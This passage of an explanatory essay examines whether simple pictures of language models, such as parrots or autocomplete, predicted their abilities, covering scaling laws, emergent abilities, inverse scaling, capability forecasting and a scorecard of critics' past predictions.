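People contributed less to the October result in computer science. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables with "or". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but their exponents still grew in proportion to *n*, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method's would. Refuting it required a method whose exponent grows more slowly, such as √*n*.

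OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's method ten days earlier with no human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People posed the problem and simplified the proof, but at least in Anthropic's case a model had the main idea.

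This result counts against the view that models reproduce what people usually write. Many papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, so a sentence about fast methods for 3-SAT would most likely have ended with the claim that none exists.

### Which parrots the proofs refute

The two results refute the claim that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, unless "rearrange" is defined so broadly that every human proof also counts as rearrangement. They also refute the claim that a model's skills always fail on unfamiliar problems, though models do fail on some, as the kiwi example shows.

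The model may well do something like guessing, with Lean rejecting the bad guesses. But Lean can only select from what it receives, and random guesses would never produce a valid 76,000-line proof. A model that guesses well enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not have the limits that people have in mind when they call a model a parrot.

The results have less bearing on Bender and Koller's original argument, because it concerned systems trained only to predict text. The models that wrote these proofs had also learned from rewards, so the proofs can't show what prediction alone would have achieved. The proofs also don't contradict the claim that a model emits one likely token after another, since it writes proofs that way too. No theorem a model proves can show that it is conscious, has goals of its own or can take responsibility for what it tells people.

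Aaronson used the word "parrots" in his headline as a joke. Many people on social media missed the joke and scolded him for belittling systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians and philosophers think such proofs miss the point of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof traditionally does more than establish that a statement is true. Mathematicians can grasp its ideas, pass them on and use them elsewhere. Each of them can also, in principle, go through the argument alone, so they don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem. No one will do that with the original Riemann proof, which would fill about 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

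De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many people regard formal proofs as the gold standard because a machine can check every step. They think the large number of proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal. Ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but people can understand them, and mathematicians have developed ways to find the errors.

This is a good argument about what mathematicians should want, and it is compatible with the claims above about what models can do. A proof that nobody understands still rules out counterexamples. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician who uses language models heavily, writes that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value whether or not the proof is illuminating. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he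 would consider the work unfinished.

Idrissi also says that, in his own use, he has seen little evidence that models can build a theory over a long stretch of work or decide which results to organise a paper around. He finds their explanations poor because they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and bury the key point in a turn of phrase. Later models could prove him wrong about these abilities.

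## Do small networks predict what large ones will do?

A small network is a better stand-in for a large one than a parrot or a table is, because it has the same design and learns in the same way. Researchers have analyzed some small networks in detail to see how they compute, but developers mostly train them to estimate how good a large model will be before they pay for it. They can often forecast the large model's loss, but forecasting what it will be able to do is much harder.

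### The formula for loss

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss falls along a regular curve as parameters, training text or computation increase. Some of these curves held over a factor of more than ten million. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

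*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the loss after pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't always know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training data. Researchers find the five constants (*E*, *A*, *B*, α and β) by fitting the formula to the results of smaller runs.

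*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for one large collection of web text. The rounded values are *E* = 1.87, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488, and α = β = 0.353. The table applies them to models with the dimensions of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Training penalty | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.181 |
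| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.155 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took roughly the same amount of computation to train. Gopher has four times as many parameters, but Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as much text, so the formula gives it the lower loss.

The exponents are small, so reducing the loss takes large increases in scale. With these constants, halving the size penalty takes about seven times as many parameters. Researchers also fit loss to computation alone, often without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all such studies get an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent and no floor, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

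A scaling curve without a floor must eventually be wrong, because it predicts losses lower than any model can reach. In 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues noticed that two of their equations contradicted each other at sizes far beyond those they had tested, and they expected their predictions to fail before that point. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

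### Bad advice from small models

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide computation between a bigger network and more text. According to the 2020 work, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens of text. Many developers followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both network size and the number of tokens should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

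The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that the 2020 experiments used the same schedule for adjusting the size of the training steps, however long the run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the 2020 parameter counts, unlike those of Hoffmann and colleagues, left out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. This table makes up a much larger share of a small network than of a large one. Developers using the small models correctly predicted that loss would keep falling, but for about two years they were wrong about how to lower it with the least compute.

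### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is the amount of training computation, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the company predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own computer code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

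This is strong evidence, because OpenAI made the forecast before it knew the result. But the company had also designed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes, and it trained the smaller models the same way as GPT-4. Forecasts can be much worse without such care. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on models that had used more computation than those it was fitted to, and found that the errors grew as the gap widened.

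Loss is easier to forecast than a particular ability because it is an average over many tokens. A life insurer can predict fairly well how many of a million customers will die next year, but not whether a particular customer will. Similarly, if thousands of skills each appeared suddenly at a different network size, average loss could still fall smoothly as networks grew. An important skill may also barely change the average because it affects very few tokens, such as the murderer's name in a detective novel.

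### Abilities that only large models have

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. They adapted the idea from Steinhardt and from Anderson's "More Is Different". A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on the 2022 paper's list.

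Adding three-digit numbers is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Someone who had seen only the first two scores would probably not have guessed the third.

Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that its design was at fault and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training computation, then did clearly better than chance without that change. Even GPT-3's developers, who knew far more about it than most people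 who call it a parrot, had mistaken a limit of its size for a possible limit of its design.

Wei and colleagues do not claim that an ability always needs a particular number of parameters. Better training text can let a smaller model gain the same ability. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later beat GPT-3 on MMLU.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A test of addition usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules of this kind produce most of the apparent jumps. If a model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each of *n* steps right, as in the Tower of Hanoi example, the chance that the whole answer is right is

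accuracy = *pⁿ*.

For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

From the second row to the last, the average number of correct steps rises by only about a quarter, but the chance of a correct answer becomes more than eight times as high. A chart of that chance would show a jump even if the model had improved gradually.

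Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also used more test questions, and with enough of them, every version did better than chance. A short test can miss a weak ability, because a model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time.

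They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option highest. When they switched to a score based on the probabilities of the options, jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA model disappeared. They could also create jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better but that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

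This explanation is convincing for arithmetic. But a smooth improvement in each step can still make a sudden difference to the person using the model. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and a program with one serious mistake may not run. All-or-nothing scores can therefore be the right way to measure whether a model is useful.

The explanation also suggests a way to forecast abilities. Researchers could measure accuracy per step in small models, extend that trend, and calculate the chance that a larger model gets every step right. This is difficult for long answers, because a small error in the forecast accuracy per step becomes a large error in the chance of success. With 100 steps, an accuracy of 0.99 per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 0.995 gives 61%. A smoother score, such as the number of wrong tokens, may also be a poor guide to whether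 the whole answer is correct. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. The number of wrong tokens was so weakly related to whether the model found the word that even a precise forecast of the first would have been little help in predicting the second.

### Thresholds of loss

Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from early in training. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school arithmetic problems in both languages), the models did no better than guessing until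 their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved.

Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if it appears only at low loss, whatever the size of the model. For the two exams, they also measured the probability each model gave to the correct option and still found the threshold.

Another result from Du and colleagues makes it unlikely that scoring alone explains the threshold. They scored RACE, a reading test that also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, in the same way as MMLU, yet RACE scores rose from the start. They think this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know a great deal already.

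A threshold of this kind has limited use for forecasting. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text with the same tokens, and researchers find a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Post-training can also change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 showed.

### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most charts of ability against size show only one model of each size, because large models are expensive to train. But training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same settings can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

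At many sizes, some networks could handle the longer numbers, others almost completely failed, and few fell in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually as the networks got larger, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could still see a sudden jump.

Suppose a small network has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. If a researcher trains one network of each size, the chance that only the large one learns the skill is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%. The researcher might then conclude that the skill needs a large network, although half of all medium ones would have learned it.

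The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, which is evidence that better scoring doesn't always reveal a smooth trend. Size did impose some limits. Networks with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. But the smallest networks that could learn the skill were well below the size at which most networks learned it.

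Zhao and colleagues did not have the compute to train large models hundreds of times, so they took existing ones and replaced part of each with random numbers. They trained 80 such copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of copies scored near zero on MMLU and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. The experiment mostly measured whether the models had relearned to answer in the right format, so it is weaker evidence about harder abilities.

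Chance can also affect when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a network learned the attention patterns that a task required. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small networks, using continuous measures such as the length of the words they produce. If a large model lacks some ability, its developer can't tell from one run whether the model is too small or whether chance delayed the ability.

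### What deserves the name emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think this debate about jumps uses the wrong definition. In physics, a property is emergent when it allows a simpler description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. An engineer can describe water by its pressure and flow without following each molecule, and that description would be just as useful if the change from molecules to fluid were gradual. A jump also isn't enough to make a property emergent. A computer program may do nothing until somebody writes its last line, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent.

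They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- A system reorganises itself as it grows, in a way that allows a simpler description.
- It changes rapidly at a critical point, as water does when it freezes.
- It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a small set of basic elements from which it can build descriptions of many things.
- It can use what it learned for one task on a different task.

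Only the first two concern growth or sudden change. To check the others, researchers have to look inside a network, so test scores alone can't establish emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish a gas, whose simple parts produce something new by interacting, from a language model, in which training adjusts each parameter to fit a vast amount of human writing. Knowledge in the model's output is less surprising when the training text contained so much of it. They regard Othello-GPT's internal board as a possible case of emergence but call the evidence that the network uses it weak. That seems too harsh, because editing the board changed the network's predictions in the expected way.

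They reserve the word "intelligence" for doing more with less, as when a physicist applies one inverse-square law to gravity, electricity and sound. By this definition, a model that outdid every mathematician would not be intelligent if it did so by accumulating an enormous number of separate skills. The definition is reasonable for people who want to explain how a model works. It is less relevant to predicting whether next year's model will be able to do a certain job, because an ability can be hard to predict whether or not it counts as emergent.

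### Trends that reverse with size

On some tasks, larger models do worse. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to answer a question that depends on the new value.

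McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, imitate bad reasoning in its training data, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow misleading examples in the prompt. People who think of a model as autocomplete would expect the first two, since a larger model is better at predicting ordinary text, and ordinary text rarely redefines a symbol such as π.

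Many of these trends did not continue at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout.

Their tentative explanation is that a small model can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, so it guesses. A medium-sized model learns the easier task and consistently gets the real one wrong. A large model recognises the real task. In one contest entry, models had to judge from the odds whether a bet had been good, when the outcome suggested the opposite. GPT-3's performance got worse with size, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend. PaLM's largest version, though, often did no better than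 its smallest. Performance can also improve with size and then worsen, as it did when McKenzie and colleagues tested whether models ignore an instruction hidden in text they are supposed to repeat.

In 2026, researchers were still finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens on between 3.9% and 11.3% of problems, depending on the test. On those problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1% and larger ones 41.5%. Selection accounts for part of this gap, because these are the problems on which the small models did better. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text did worse than a smaller one. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the reversals but left 96. However, *Inverse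 Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy.

### Forecasting test scores

Reversals, jumps and other departures from a simple curve are common enough to matter for forecasting. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

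Scores on the same test could also follow different patterns in two studies. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but did show one across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training collections seemed to produce better models.

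These results describe the forecasting methods in use at the time, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might overcome the problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews several attempts. When researchers control the training closely, accuracy often follows a simple curve, and they can forecast it directly from computation. In more realistic conditions, some researchers forecast loss from computation and then accuracy from loss. Others group test questions and forecast results only for the groups that behave regularly.

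*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network trained on the training histories of openly available models. The network takes a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, and predicts its later accuracy. Across 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. This is real progress, but despite the low average, the error could still be large on a single test where accuracy suddenly jumps. The method also relies on past accuracy, which is little help when a model has only been guessing.

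### When extrapolation has worked

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how small a network can be and still help forecast a larger one's loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model with 268 million. They got accurate forecasts only when they tuned the small models thoroughly, by trying many combinations of settings such as the size of each training step. With four combinations for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

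Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Researchers who concluded that very small models are useless for forecasting may therefore have studied badly tuned ones.

How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Lourie and colleagues' forecasts worked for models about eight times larger, or roughly 60 times as much computation if the training text grows in proportion. When they extended the curves much further, fits to different samples of runs diverged. Far from the data, the forecast depends mostly on the floor, *E*, and small models are so far above it that they give little information about its value. OpenAI successfully extrapolated by a factor of 10,000 in computation, but its smaller runs spanned a factor of about a million,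 which probably helped determine the shape of the curve.

The training text also has to stay the same. If it does, two models with equal loss usually have similar abilities, so a developer can choose the better of two designs by comparing their losses, without knowing which abilities will result. Lourie and colleagues tried this on normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a transformer within a workable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle where in each layer to put this step. They reached the answer that most developers now accept by training small models, using about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters. They warn that the method fails when the training text changes, because equal loss then no longer implies similar abilities.

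To forecast a particular ability, researchers also need small models that sometimes succeed. Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation. The company fitted the curve

average of −log(success rate) = *k*₁ × *C*^(−*k*₂),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The logarithm makes progress visible while a model still fails nearly every time. Success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% become 6.9, 4.6 and 2.3, which fall in equal steps. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its forecasts were accurate for most of them, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

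OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only for problems that every small model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts. If a model fails every attempt, researchers can't tell whether it would succeed once in a million attempts or never, and they have no trend to extend.

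## How forecasts based on small pictures turned out

When people have no trend to extend, they often forecast what models will do from their idea of what kind of thing a model is. Several well-known critics have made such forecasts publicly and explained their reasoning, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions.

### Three plus five

One of the plainest predictions appears in an appendix to Bender and Koller's 2020 article about the octopus. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and concluded from its five responses that the problem was beyond it. They said they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text, reasoning that a sum has to be interpreted in the world of arithmetic, which a system trained on text alone cannot reach.

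GPT-3 was a pure language model in this sense. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in the test and most of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have copied most of its answers.

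Bender and Koller may have meant sums in general, because "three plus five equals eight" surely appears on the web. Even a table of word counts like Shannon's could complete the phrase. Someone who thought of GPT-3 as autocomplete should therefore have expected it to get this sum right.

Their other examples are harder to judge. Models trained on text from across the web readily give advice about bears, but nobody has tested a model trained only on messages from two islanders.

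### Cutting and pasting

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a set of prompts that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 has the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

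Marcus and Davis explained these failures by saying that GPT-3 does "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting". They thought it wrote about death because similar words often follow phrases like "So you drink it". They concluded that more data produces more fluent language but not trustworthy intelligence. GPT-3 did give the right answer about the juice when they turned the story into a multiple-choice question, but they pointed out that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

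*My Bet* describes how Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. He gave it credit for four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. In the new version's answer to the grape juice prompt, the thirsty person took a sip to find out whether the juice spoils the taste. The new version also answered between five and seven correctly out of nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had given the model the answers to Marcus's prompts.

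Alexander graded the answers himself, sometimes generously. In his title, he attributes the improvement to model size, but OpenAI had also begun training its models to follow instructions, and his test can't show how much each change contributed.

One of the disputed answers supports the autocomplete picture. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", both GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". Marcus counted this as a mistake because people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. Alexander replied that Americans rarely say they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for the next word. When he reworded the prompt to ask about the person's first language, the model answered "English".

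Marcus responded by offering a bet, which is reproduced in *GPT-4*, a page of excerpts from Alexander's blog. He wrote that if GPT-4 had basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would need only a day with it to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Nobody held the contest on those terms, but Marcus would very probably have won. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it warned that the model still made reasoning errors. That summer, Davis and Scott Aaronson gave GPT-4 105 original science and mathematics problems, and it got many of them wrong even with calculation tools.

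Marcus was right that the next model would fail at something, but most of the failures he and Davis had chosen soon disappeared. Alexander said this doesn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since a better version of ELIZA could also be rid of every fault people pointed out and still be nothing like a person.

*My Bet* is named after another bet. A reader called Vitor wrote that image generators confuse the objects in a prompt because they lack "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving this would require something close to general AI. Vitor and Alexander agreed on five difficult prompts and a deadline of June 2025. In July 2025, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures made by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

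### An object on a table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explains this.

By 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind. Most of their training text dated from before October 2021, so they had not learned the answer from the interview. LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone states the fact explicitly, but people write about spilled drinks, trolleys and trays, and a network can learn the rule from many such passages.

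In 2023 LeCun gave a more general argument under the heading "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it. As in the Tower of Hanoi example, if each token has a chance *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same chance of being correct. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes a further step in the argument, which is that a model learns from text people wrote, so once it makes a mistake no person would make, it is continuing text unlike its training data and is likely to make more mistakes.

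The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. In the discussion below the article, one reader objected that a model can correct a wrong answer while writing out its working. A defender of LeCun's argument reported that GPT-4 had played legal chess moves for much longer than its predecessor before losing track of the board. The release of o1 in 2024 made the formula still harder to defend, since o1 does better on many problems when it writes thousands of tokens before answering.

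LeCun had a point about imitation, though. His slides proposed that systems should learn from the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning does a version of this by training a model on text it has generated, including its mistakes. But it has improved autoregressive models instead of replacing them. In a debate in March 2023, LeCun predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using such models five years later. That deadline is March 2028, and the leading chatbots were still autoregressive in late 2026.

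Yann LeCun's examples from the physical world have held up longer. In 2023 Citi Newsroom quoted him as saying that AI could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn in ten minutes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* shows him repeating the dishwasher example in 2024 and saying that no system learns to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. In September 2025 the company Figure released a video of a robot loading a dishwasher, but the robot had trained on many demonstrations.

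According to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun said in January 2025 that there was "absolutely no way" that autoregressive models of the current type would reach human intelligence. This forecast will be hard to judge without an agreed test of human intelligence. He has kept his general position, and Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still saw world models as the next frontier. By world models he means systems that predict what will happen if they take a given action.

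### Hofstadter changes his mind

In 1981 Douglas Hofstadter criticised Searle for making a vast program look small, but he underestimated neural networks himself. In 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless". The model had been asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it had answered October 2016.

In an interview the next year, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that computers could in principle rival human intelligence, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. One reason he gave was that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. His own theory of the mind depends on loops. A language model does have a kind of loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next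 input, but people can easily miss this if they picture only a single pass through the network.

### The individual predictions

The table includes only predictions that people explicitly based on a small mental picture of computation. The last row covers McCoy and colleagues' work on ciphers, where the prediction based on the autocomplete picture was correct.

| Who and when | Prediction | Picture behind it | Outcome |
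|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Text gives no access to arithmetic | Wrong (GPT-3, 2020) |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | More data will not make such models trustworthy | Cutting and pasting | Mixed. Newer models fixed most of the examples by 2022 but remained unreliable |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with its table | Text leaves out everyday physics | Wrong by 2023 |
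| Marcus, 2022 | GPT-4 will show many reasoning failures within a day | The same design with more data | Very probably right (2023) |
| Vitor, 2022 | Fixing image generators' mix-ups will take something close to general AI | No internal world model | Lost the bet (2025) |
| LeCun, 2023 | Errors will ruin long answers | A chain of guesses with no way back | Wrong as a general rule by 2024 |
| LeCun, March 2023 | Nobody sensible will use autoregressive models in five years | The same chain of guesses | Open until March 2028 |
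| Hofstadter, before 2023 | Machines that rival people are very far off | A one-way network cannot think deeply | He gave it up in 2023 |
| McCoy and colleagues, 2023 | Models will do better when the right answer is likely text | A text predictor | Right for GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024) |

This rule excludes some famous misses. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. But he based his guess on a grand idea of chess rather than a small picture of a machine. Marcus called a July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but his reason isn't recorded with the remark. *Imitating Imitation* quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti, who in 2020 called the view of GPT-3 as the beginning of general AI "uninformed science fiction". That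 is a judgement about what GPT-3 was, and no test result would settle it.

### Forecasters with money at stake

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the record was then 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the record was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the record was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

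The forecasters also expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because no model could come close to solving it.

Google's Minerva, which set the record on MATH, had been trained only to predict text, including a lot of mathematical text. Google announced it on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, because the record was then about 7%. A single deadline is therefore a poor test of how well the forecasters understood the technology. But timing doesn't explain the larger error, because a separate team paid by Steinhardt had given only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

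Forecasters then adjusted quickly. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that MATH scores reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below the middle of his own forecast. The crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate. He had listed possible sources of improvement in advance, such as larger models and better written-out working, and most of them contributed.

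The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

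| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

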